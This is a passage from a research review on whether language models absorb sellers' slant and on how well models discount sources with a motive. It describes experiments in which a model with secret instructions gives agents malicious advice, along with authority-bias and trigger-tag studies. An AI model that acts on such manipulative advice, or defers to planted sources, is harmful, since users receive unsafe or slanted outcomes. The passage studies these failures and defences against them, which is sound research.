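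Each question also needs a baseline answer built from sources without a stake in the topic. The auditor should code frames as well as facts, using a checklist of what an answer compares and what it leaves out. Coders shouldn't know whether a text came from a model, a company or an independent source. Where independent experts disagree, as they do on vaping, the baseline has to be a range of answers.

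The auditor must also hold the question fixed while varying the interested parties' share of the training text, as the state media study did by varying the language. The auditor should switch retrieval off, or ask each question with it off and on, as Monaco and colleagues did. For open models, the auditor can ask the base version the same questions to see what post-training changed.

The four audits with the most complete methods each have some of these features, but none varies the interested share of training text.

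| Audit | Baseline | Codes frames | Varies interested share | Web search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Edited abstracts and experts' ratings | Yes | No | Yes |
| *What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm* | Published research | Yes | No | Not recorded |
| Trabelsi and colleagues | Official records | No | No | Yes |
| Parikh | None | No | No | Yes, apart from one check |

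To measure a slant, an auditor could adapt the comparison of sponsored with independent studies from medical research. The auditor would collect sellers' and independent writers' text on the same question, code both groups with one checklist, and then see which group the model's answers resemble more. For each item on the checklist:

closeness to sellers = (model's rate − independent rate) / (sellers' rate − independent rate)

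The score is 0 if the model mentions the item as often as independent writers do, and 1 if it does so as often as sellers do.

### A worked example

Imagine an audit of advice about air purifiers, with 50 questions, search switched off and these invented results:

| Item in the answer | Sellers' guides | Independent guides | Model's answers | Closeness to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares machines by airflow | 90% | 60% | 85% | 0.83 |
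| Gives the price of replacement filters | 20% | 80% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Suggests opening a window | 10% | 70% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Asks whether the reader needs a purifier | 5% | 55% | 20% | 0.70 |

The average closeness is 0.76, so the answers are about three quarters of the way from the independent guides to the sellers' guides. A model that simply reproduced the mixture of text it had trained on would score 0.76 if sellers had written 76% of that text.

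This shows that the answers are slanted, but not why. Suppose sellers wrote 80% of the text about purifiers in the language of the first test, but only 40% in a second language. The auditor asks the same questions in the second language, compares the answers with translations of the same guides, and gets a score of 0.51. The drop of 0.25 could have come from the language itself, for instance if the model's post-training differed between the two languages. To check, the auditor repeats the procedure for electric kettles, where the sellers' share is the same in both languages, and the score drops by 0.05. Subtracting this leaves a drop of 0.20 associated with the sellers' share of the purifier text. If the model reproduced the mixture exactly, the drop would have been 0.40, so the effect is about half as large as the theory predicts.

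With 50 questions, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a drop of 0.20 could easily be chance. With 200 questions, the standard error would be about 0.06, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Both figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the four items were unrelated, but an answer that omits filter prices probably omits the other drawbacks too. Asking the same 50 questions repeatedly wouldn't help much, since a model tends to answer the same question in similar ways.

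Two problems would remain even with thousands of questions. The first is that speakers of the first language may live where the air is dirtier, so advice that favours purifiers may suit them better. The auditor could reduce this problem by stating the reader's city in every question and by using many products so that no single one decides the result. The second is covert sponsorship. If a quarter of the "independent" guides really came from sellers, the independent rate for filter prices would appear to be 65% instead of 80%, and the model's closeness on that item would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. An audit whose baseline included papers like the ghostwritten glyphosate review would therefore understate the slant.

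### Tracing an answer to its documents

An outside audit can only show that a model's answers change along with the share of text written by interested parties. Training data attribution works from inside the model and estimates which training documents contributed to a given output. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides such methods into two kinds. Some infer the source after the fact from the model's output or internal activity, so they work on existing models, but their results are only probable. Others put markers into the data or the model beforehand, which gives firmer results but requires the developer to change how it prepares the data or trains the model.

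Methods that look for the source of a model's answer after the fact can easily mistake a document on the same subject for one that supports the answer. To test for this, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, generated 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine open models further on them, and asked the models short questions that the articles answered. They also made "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out the facts needed for the answers. A method that only matches topics would tend to choose these.

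The best of eleven text-search methods put a correct document in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. Adding information about the model's internal activity raised this to 42.3%. A scoring system that Li and colleagues trained to reject anti-documents reached 52.2%. These averages include four conditions that disguised the question, for example by surrounding it with irrelevant text.

For purifiers, the equivalent test would be to tell a manufacturer's page from a consumer magazine's review of the same machine. The two may share most of their vocabulary, but perhaps only one supports the answer's claim that filters are cheap. A frame, such as comparing purifiers by airflow, would be harder to trace than a claim because it could come from thousands of pages, none of them essential. Li and colleagues also separate their task of finding documents that support an answer from the causal question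 of which documents changed the model, and inheritance depends on the latter.

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the dataset an answer probably came from. They gave each training dataset its own tag and trained the models on every example in two forms, one ordinary and one with a special trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer can then add the trigger to a prompt to get the tag along with the answer. With five datasets and two models of 8 billion parameters, the tag was correct about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a small separate classifier. But when the researchers restricted answers on two of the datasets to a single letter, methods that rely on the answer's text failed badly, while the trained-in tags remained mostly accurate.

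The five datasets cover different material, including medical conversations and questions about hazardous knowledge, so a model can often guess the right tag from the subject of the question. Sellers and independent reviewers write about the same subjects, so a more relevant test would give each group's text about purifiers its own tag. Mo and colleagues also taught their models to refuse questions connected with a chosen dataset, which worked almost perfectly. This would be a crude remedy for a slanted dataset, because the model would refuse to discuss purifiers at all.

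Outsiders can't use either approach on most commercial models. The methods in *DataDignity* need the candidate training documents, and the better ones also need the model's internal activity. The tags in *DEBUGLM* have to be part of training from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic could use these approaches on their own models, but outside researchers would need a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. They could score the same purifier answers for closeness and also trace them to training documents. If the two methods agreed, auditors would have more reason to trust closeness scores for models whose training data they can't see.

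## Experiments on people: conflicted advisers and the limits of disclosure

Disclosure is the usual remedy for human advisers with a conflict of interest, but in experiments on people it often fails, and sometimes it leaves the people it should protect worse off. Many doctors, stock analysts and academics have to reveal who pays them, so that other people can give their advice less weight. Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests that this should work, since a seller can't, on average, fool buyers who know what the seller wants. If an auditor traced a chatbot's advice on air purifiers to sellers' pages, the obvious remedy would again be disclosure, either to the user who reads the answer or to the model as it trains.

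### Jars of coins

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005, and Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes it in full. Some of the 147 student participants were estimators, who guessed how much money was in each of six jars, and the rest were advisers, who suggested a value. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

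Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. Others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. Some estimators were not told about this conflict. Others saw a note in large bold type, just below the adviser's suggestion, explaining that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator guessed.

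| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their private estimates hardly changed, but their suggestions exceeded those estimates by $7.10 when the estimator knew about the conflict and by $3.32 when the estimator didn't. Estimators who knew seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors were larger and they earned 34 cents less per jar, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

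With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right. But most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice could accidentally bring a guess closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. The jar experiment is therefore better evidence about how advisers behave than about how well estimators respond.

### House prices

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used a task that people were better at, guessing the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. All 261 participants saw a photograph, a map and basic details of each house, but only the advisers saw its tax valuation and the sale prices of similar houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and before the last two rounds everyone learned the price of the previous house, so estimators had some chance to catch a dishonest adviser. When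 disclosure was required, advisers had to write it out by hand.

Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,138 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. The estimators guessed about $203,000 on average with no conflict, $221,209 with a hidden one and $229,605 with a disclosed one. They earned $1.86, $1.37 and $0.87 per house, respectively. The difference in guesses between hidden and disclosed conflicts could be due to chance, but the drop in pay from $1.37 to $0.87 is unlikely to be.

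According to Cain, the estimators took an average of $25,609 off the advice when they knew about the conflict and $11,216 when they didn't. But advisers who disclosed a conflict were suggesting $51,562 more than they privately believed, so the estimators discounted the advice insufficiently, removing only about half of the exaggeration.

The estimators removed about half of the exaggeration when the conflict was disclosed, compared with about 36% when it was hidden. They still did worse with disclosure because the advisers exaggerated nearly two thirds more. If the advisers had not reacted to disclosure and the estimators had still removed half, about $16,000 of exaggeration would have remained in their guesses, compared with $20,000 when the conflict was hidden and $26,000 when it was disclosed. This calculation is rough, since estimators might have removed a smaller share of the exaggeration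 if the advice had looked less extreme.

### Why readers discount too little

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number after seeing it, even with good reason to ignore it. Cain and Moore tested this with 112 students, who could win prizes for accurate answers to questions such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some were also warned that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers followed the suggestions anyway, and the warnings made no significant difference. Nobody in this experiment could react to the warnings by exaggerating more, so the warnings failed entirely because of how the students read the suggestions.

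Anchors also influence people who have good reason to expect manipulation. In a mock trial that Cain describes, the injured party asked for either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, although the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

A disclosure can even make a source more persuasive. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments with a blog post that praised a website for finding a flat to rent. Some readers also saw a statement, in large bold type, that the website had paid for the post. These readers were more likely to say they would click on the link and take the blogger's advice, and they rated the blogger as more expert. Fewer than half of them remembered the disclosure. When Sah's team asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure,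 the post became less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as it had been without one.

Sah found the same with a video of a surgeon explaining treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% of the men watching chose surgery, compared with 65% when the surgeon didn't mention it. Readers and patients may take a tie to a product or treatment as a sign of expertise, which it sometimes is.

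The blog experiments come closest to the text that language models train on. Sah's team also examined more than 150,000 posts from 99 leading fashion and beauty blogs and found disclosures in only 346 (about 0.2%). Companies probably paid for many more, so a developer who relied on authors' disclosures to find text from interested parties would miss most of it.

People may also not care about a conflict of interest. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, patients received a letter before their appointment if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of them knew about the ties. The patients who received this letter trusted their doctors as much as those who received an ordinary letter, and were no more likely to miss or cancel their appointments. With about 1,900 patients, the trial would probably have detected even a small loss of trust. Sah suggests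 that the patients were motivated to keep trusting their doctors because it is hard to look for another one when ill.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Loewenstein and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

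The 2011 paper tested both. Of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure, many made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased, expecting people to see through anything too extreme. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

Exaggeration is also the part of the result that has held up best. Sah repeated the house-price experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a successful replication. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure led the people receiving advice to guess higher or discount the advice more. When Sah combined the new and original results in a meta-analysis, these people were still financially worse off with disclosure.

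### Feeling obliged to take bad advice

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) studied a different problem, in which people follow advice they don't trust. Half of the 240 members of the public recruited in Pittsburgh had to choose between rolling die A and die B for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Die A was clearly better. In an earlier test, 98% of people preferred it, and on average they would have paid about three times as much for its prizes. The choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need an expert.

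Each chooser received written advice from another participant, who then watched the chooser decide. Some advisers had a conflict of interest, because they would get their own roll only if the chooser picked die B. Most of these advisers recommended die B. Of the choosers who got this bad advice, 52% (about 21 of 40) followed it when the conflict was hidden and 81% (about 29 of 36) followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, and they were less pleased with their choice.

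Loewenstein and colleagues describe two sources of this pressure. One is insinuation anxiety, the fear that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of bias. The other is the panhandler effect, in which the disclosure works like a request for a favour because the chooser now knows that the adviser will lose out if they refuse. In later experiments that Sah summarises, compliance was 84% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person but 52% when a third party did. Compliance also fell from 88% to 50% when choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left.

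The pressure also appears outside the laboratory. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered passengers who completed a survey a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

### When disclosure helps

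Disclosure can also make advice less biased. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect of disclosure depends on what advisers think their role demands. Disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary people played financial advisers, a role in which they expected self-interest, and to reduce it when they played medical advisers, a role in which they expected the patient to come first. It typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers too, which is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about professionals from coin-jar experiments with students.

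Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that such experiments make it too obvious when an adviser is lying. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers learned that one option was clearly better, so recommending the other was dishonest, whereas the financial advisers could have believed their own advice. They make a similar point about two other studies in which disclosure worked. In one, advisers often gave values outside the possible range, and feedback exposed the lie. In the other, investors could punish bad advisers with certainty.

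They argue that real bias is often sincere. Many doctors with ties to opioid manufacturers probably believed that the drugs were right for their patients. Cain has an academic stake in this reply because it defends Cain's earlier experiments, but the point about sincerity is plausible for sellers too. The people who write a purifier company's website may well think that most homes need a purifier.

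Disclosure has a clearer benefit when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When advisers had no choice about their incentives, disclosure made their advice worse. It was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 when the conflict was hidden. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between pay for accuracy and pay for a high estimate. Only 33% chose the conflict if they would have to disclose it, compared with 63% if they wouldn't. The advice was then 8 dots too high on average with disclosure and 62 without it, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 16% accepted the conflict when they had to disclose it, compared with 39% when they didn't.

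Evidence from disclosure laws is less clear. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites a study that found a Massachusetts law reduced doctors' prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But prescriptions fell for both cheap generics and branded drugs, so the law may not have corrected bias. After a federal law took effect in 2012, drug companies' average payments to doctors hardly changed, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

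The wording of a disclosure may matter too. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, showed people an email in which an insurance agent recommended one of two identical car policies. Readers discounted the recommendation when the agent disclosed a higher commission on that policy, and discounted it more when the email added that the law required the disclosure. They probably saw disclosure as a sign of honesty only when it seemed voluntary. But Sah reports experiments in which trust fell by a similar amount whether disclosure was voluntary or required, so this effect may not be reliable.

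### The need for a comparison

In the last of the 2011 studies, people who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it nearly at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, even this seemed to work only when four things were true together:

1. A disclosure identified the unbiased advice as unbiased.
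2. A disclosure identified the biased advice as coming from someone with a conflict.
3. The biased advice was clearly biased.
4. Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

For someone buying a purifier, this would mean seeing the manufacturer's guide next to an independent review, with each labelled correctly and an obvious difference between them. The independent review may not exist on a topic that interested parties dominate. Advocacy framing also makes the third condition, an obvious difference, hard to meet. A house price $50,000 above everyone else's looks suspicious, but a guide that leaves out the price of filters looks normal until the reader sees another that includes it.

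Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona who extended the coin-jar research, also found that mandatory disclosure helps laypeople when unbiased advisers are available. But in most cases where a conflicted adviser still gave unbiased advice, disclosure may have hurt the people advised. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes a related effect, the disclosure penalty, which Sah warns could lead people to disregard valuable advice. A reader who throws out a manufacturer's accurate airflow measurements makes the same mistake.

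### How much a conflict costs a research paper

In most of these experiments, people used advice to make a decision. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a conflict of interest reduces belief in published research. Academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults read the main findings of a series of studies and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest and rated how this changed their trust.

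Trust fell by 28% on average. For economics papers, it fell by 34% among the public and 25% among a group of leading economists. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a firm that used such strategies, trust fell by 36% among economists who study industries but only 15% among those who study finance.

The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Control over the data could matter more. Trust fell by 52% if a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if the company gave up that right. Barrios and colleagues think the small effect of the fee's size fits unconscious bias better than the idea that researchers sell their conclusions.

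Barrios and colleagues also measure a paper's value by how far it should move a reader's belief. They estimate that a paper with a conflict is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without one. The fall in trust is smaller because readers already suspect some papers of having conflicts, which lowers their first rating. Suppose, for example, that a drug has a 50% chance of working. An independent trial gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable result raises the chance that it works to 80%. If a sponsor turns 40% of unfavourable results into favourable ones, a favourable result raises the chance to only 63%. The sponsored trial moves the reader's belief by 13 points instead of 30, so it is worth 57% less.

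In this invented example, sponsored trials are favourable 1.4 times as often as independent ones, about the ratio that Barrios and colleagues found in medicine. A discount of 39% would then be too small. But if sponsors also choose better drugs to test, the right discount could be lower, and the survey can't show whether readers discount too much or too little.

The percentages are also approximate, because participants chose phrases and the researchers converted them into numbers. The researchers counted a "serious" loss of trust as 50%, but GPT-4 Omni, which they used to check the conversion, gave 75%. The comparisons between conflicts are more reliable than the 28% figure. What people do may differ from what they say in a survey. Another study the paper cites found that disclosing a conflict made medical research only 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of important studies for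 family doctors.

### What could carry over to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people. The one exception is that Barrios and colleagues also had GPT-4 Omni simulate answers to their survey. Its loss of trust was similar to people's, and closer to the economists' than to the general public's. But imitating survey answers is different from learning from sellers' text or advising a user, so the following predictions are analogies with people, not findings about models:

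1. A model that learns which documents come from sellers will discount them too little. In the invented purifier audit, labelling the sellers' guides would lower the model's closeness score from 0.76, but the score would stay well above 0.
2. Labels will work better when the model also has independent text on the same question, with its own label. Researchers could test this by keeping the sellers' documents fixed and adding independent ones, some labelled and some not.
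3. A label that gives only the existence of a stake will do nearly as well as one that gives the amount.
4. Some labels will backfire. A model might treat "written by the manufacturer" as a mark of expertise and give the text more weight.

The first two predictions have the strongest support from the human experiments. The need to see both pieces of advice at once is harder to apply to training, where a seller's guide and an independent review may appear far apart. It applies easily to web search, where the system can give the model both pages together. The prediction about amounts is weaker, since it rests on what people said about their trust, and people's reasons for ignoring the size of a fee may not apply to a model.

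Social pressure has no obvious counterpart in training. In the die-roll study, an adviser watched people choose, and many changed their minds once the adviser had gone. When a model is trained to predict a sales page, there is no adviser present to offend, and the page's writer won't find out whether the model adopts its claims. The jump from 52% to 81% is therefore a poor reason to expect labelling training documents to backfire.

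Exaggeration is a more realistic worry, but only for text that hasn't been written yet. A buying guide from 2015 can't become more extreme because a developer labels it in 2026. The better comparison for existing text is the calculation in which the house-price advisers don't react to disclosure, and in that calculation disclosure helps. Cain and Moore's warnings about population figures are a reason for caution, because the suggested answers were fixed there too and the warnings had no effect.

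If sellers learned that developers were labelling their pages, some might make stronger claims to offset the expected discount, as the advisers did with the jars and the houses. Businesses that already plant articles for AI assistants would have the motive and the skills to do this. Other sellers might try to avoid the label by hiding who wrote the text, as Monsanto did with the glyphosate review. Labels could also discourage conflicts of interest, as when advisers turned down a conflict they would have had to disclose. A review site could give up its commissions to be labelled independent, but a manufacturer will always have a stake in its own product.

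## Tests of models as readers: do they discount a source with a motive?

Language models can discount advice from a source with a motive, and some do it much as people do when the tests are short and tidy. They are far less reliable with real advertisements. When models released in 2026 worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, they often followed advice that they could identify as harmful when asked. All of these tests used text in the model's prompt, so they don't show whether a model discounted similar text during training.

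### How much a rational reader would discount

To judge a model's vigilance, researchers need a standard for how much discounting is right. Wu and colleagues use a Bayesian model from psychology, in which a speaker who recommends something weighs the listener's interests against their own:

speaker's payoff = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

The weight λ (lambda) is 1 for a perfectly altruistic speaker and 0 for a perfectly selfish one. Speakers tend to make the recommendation with the higher payoff. A vigilant listener knows this and infers from the recommendation what the product is probably worth.

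Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 10 on a purifier that is worth either 2 or 8 to the buyer. At λ = 0.9, the salesperson's payoff is 8.2 if the purifier is good and 2.8 if it is bad, a difference of 5.4. At λ = 0.3, the payoffs are 9.4 and 7.6, a difference of 1.8. The more selfish salesperson cares less about which purifier the buyer gets, so the buyer can learn less about quality from the recommendation.

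The size of the commission matters too, because it competes with the salesperson's other options. Suppose the salesperson could instead recommend a rival machine that is worth 5 to the buyer and pays no commission. In the Bayesian model, the probability of each recommendation is proportional to e raised to the power of its payoff, multiplied by a constant (1 in this example). If the buyer starts with even odds, the chance that a recommended purifier is the good one is:

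| | Commission of 1 | Commission of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 93% | 86% |
| λ = 0.3 | 65% | 50% |

In the bottom right cell, the salesperson recommends the purifier more than 99% of the time whether it is good or bad, so the buyer should ignore the advice.

### Three experiments on vigilance

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant them to see. Two copies of a model estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a picture contained. Player 2's pictures were harder than player 1's but had the same answers. After a first guess, player 2 saw either a number that player 1 had offered as advice or player 1's actual answer, which player 2 had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also moved them more when the two players shared rewards than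 when the players competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way to player 1's number, whereas people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers.

The next experiment varied the motive more finely. Language models read recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four people who differed in how close they were to the listener, and each person stood to earn one of four amounts. The models rated the recommended option and, in separate conversations, rated how trustworthy each person was and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues put the trust and payment ratings into the Bayesian model and measured how well its predictions correlated with the language models' ratings of the option.

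For the larger models without built-in reasoning, the correlation ranged from 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.91 for GPT-4o. Their ratings matched people's even more closely, at 0.92 to 0.94. The reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. The second situation is closer to how people use chatbots.

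These correlations show that a model's ratings rise and fall in the right places, but not that they fall far enough. A model that always discounted only a third as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1, so this measure can't detect people's usual mistake of discounting too little. The Bayesian model also took each language model's own trust ratings as given, so a language model that trusted everyone too much could still score well. And each model judged all 16 combinations of person and payment in one conversation, which made the differences between them easy to notice.

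In the last experiment, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good each product was. The models also rated how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal. The correlation with the Bayesian model fell below 0.2 in every condition and was close to zero in several.

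Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight of them. The largest rise was from −0.01 to 0.31, for GPT-4o. Even with this sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one condition fell from 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts to zero for the longest quarter. Web pages that sell things are often longer than a YouTube sponsorship, so models may account for a seller's motives even less when processing those pages.

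A low correlation doesn't always mean that a model was gullible. Long transcripts usually contain more facts about the product, and a model that used them would depart from a formula based only on trust and payment. Wu and colleagues mention that the models may also have been judging the speaker's competence, which the formula leaves out. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the three experiments on current ones.

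### Measuring the size of the discount

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hint shifts a model's answers, which a correlation can't show. They gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". They asked each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and compared the probability of the suggested answer.

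In one test, Guo and colleagues stated in the prompt how often the source of the hint was right. A reader who has no idea of the answer and believes this figure should give the suggested answer exactly that probability. A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing and should have no effect, and one that is right 5% of the time should make its answer seem less likely. When the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the effect of the hint, measured in log-odds, should have grown by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, or about 25% and 7% of the correct amount. Both models moved towards the hint even when the stated accuracy was 0%.

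The models gave a malicious person's hint less weight than a dog's, but they should have given it none. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44, enough to raise its probability from 25% to 34%. A hint from "my dog" raised the log-odds by at least 2, enough to raise the probability from 25% to 71%. A warning not to trust a quoted passage also reduced the passage's effect but did not eliminate it.

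Larger models may do better, since these have only about 2 billion parameters and the smallest models also did worst in Wu and colleagues' experiments. There is a little evidence for this. When Barrios and colleagues gave their conflict-of-interest survey to GPT-4o, they added a case based on real research, in which central bank employees had found that their banks' bond purchases raised economic output. They calculated that a rational reader who knew the research should trust such a paper about 16% less. GPT-4o's trust fell by about 20%. But it answered on a seven-point scale, where "somewhat undermines my trust" counts as a drop of roughly 20%, so the close match may be partly luck. The survey also stated the conflict outright, which advertisements and ghostwritten papers rarely do.

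### Sources that look trustworthy

When a text doesn't reveal its author's motive, a model has to judge it by other signs, many of which an interested party can imitate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims moved models more when the source seemed more credible, and that results from a lookup tool were especially influential. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that calling a source "verified" could lead models to give more wrong answers than a user's own suggestion did. It also found that reducing deference to users did little to reduce deference to sources. A chatbot that readily contradicts its user may therefore still accept the claims on a manufacturer's page.

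In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check the substance of a claim or only its style. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of, for example, the share of customers a company keeps. In some chats, one analyst backed an estimate of 75% with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, which is impossible with data on 2,400 accounts. When the models reviewed this claim on its own, they nearly always caught the problem. In the chats, however, impossible statistics increased the analyst's persuasiveness about three quarters as much as valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible margin in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and it still sided with the analyst in 65% of those traces.

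Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make. They conclude that prompts like this produce blanket scepticism, because models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. The two strongest models were a little more selective than this conclusion suggests. On a scale where 1 means adopting the analyst's estimate and 0 means following the other sources, the checklist lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04. However, a real user wouldn't know in advance which checks to list.

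This experiment is about false statistics, but its result is also relevant to sponsored research. A ghostwritten review has the style of independent science and may contain no impossible numbers, so a model would have even less to detect.

A source can still influence a model that has been told to ignore it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

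### Agents that follow bad advice

The most recent evidence on large models comes from *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best of several online listings when one was a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions as an outside adviser. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

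Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Models that did well without advice were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. Opus 4.8 lost 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. The results for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them in the website set.

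Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the adviser's suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could tell good advice from bad, but they often didn't use this ability when deciding what to do. Yun and colleagues found a similar gap with spin in medical abstracts.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, prompts the model in separate conversations to say what it would do without advice and to rate the suggested action. A formula then combines these answers with a running estimate of how useful the adviser has been.

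| Share of tasks solved (about) | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning sentence | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the models did about as well as they had without an adviser, whichever kind of adviser they had. The harness protected them largely by getting them to rely on their own judgement, so they lost most of the benefit of good advice. That may be acceptable for an agent that can already do the task. The harness would be less useful to someone asking which purifier to buy, because the model's only information about purifiers is what others have written.

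These agents also had to infer the adviser's motive, whereas Wu and colleagues told their models what each recommender would earn. Sellers' motives are usually easier to infer. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studies a case where the motive is plain, because the companies that provide software tools also write the descriptions agents use to choose between tools.

### Knowing the motive and serving it

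A model can also detect a person's motive and treat it as a reason to give the answer that person would prefer. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some versions the company was on course to reach the target, and in others it would fall $30,000 short unless it made cuts. So and Imas instructed the models to be objective and to consider long-term value.

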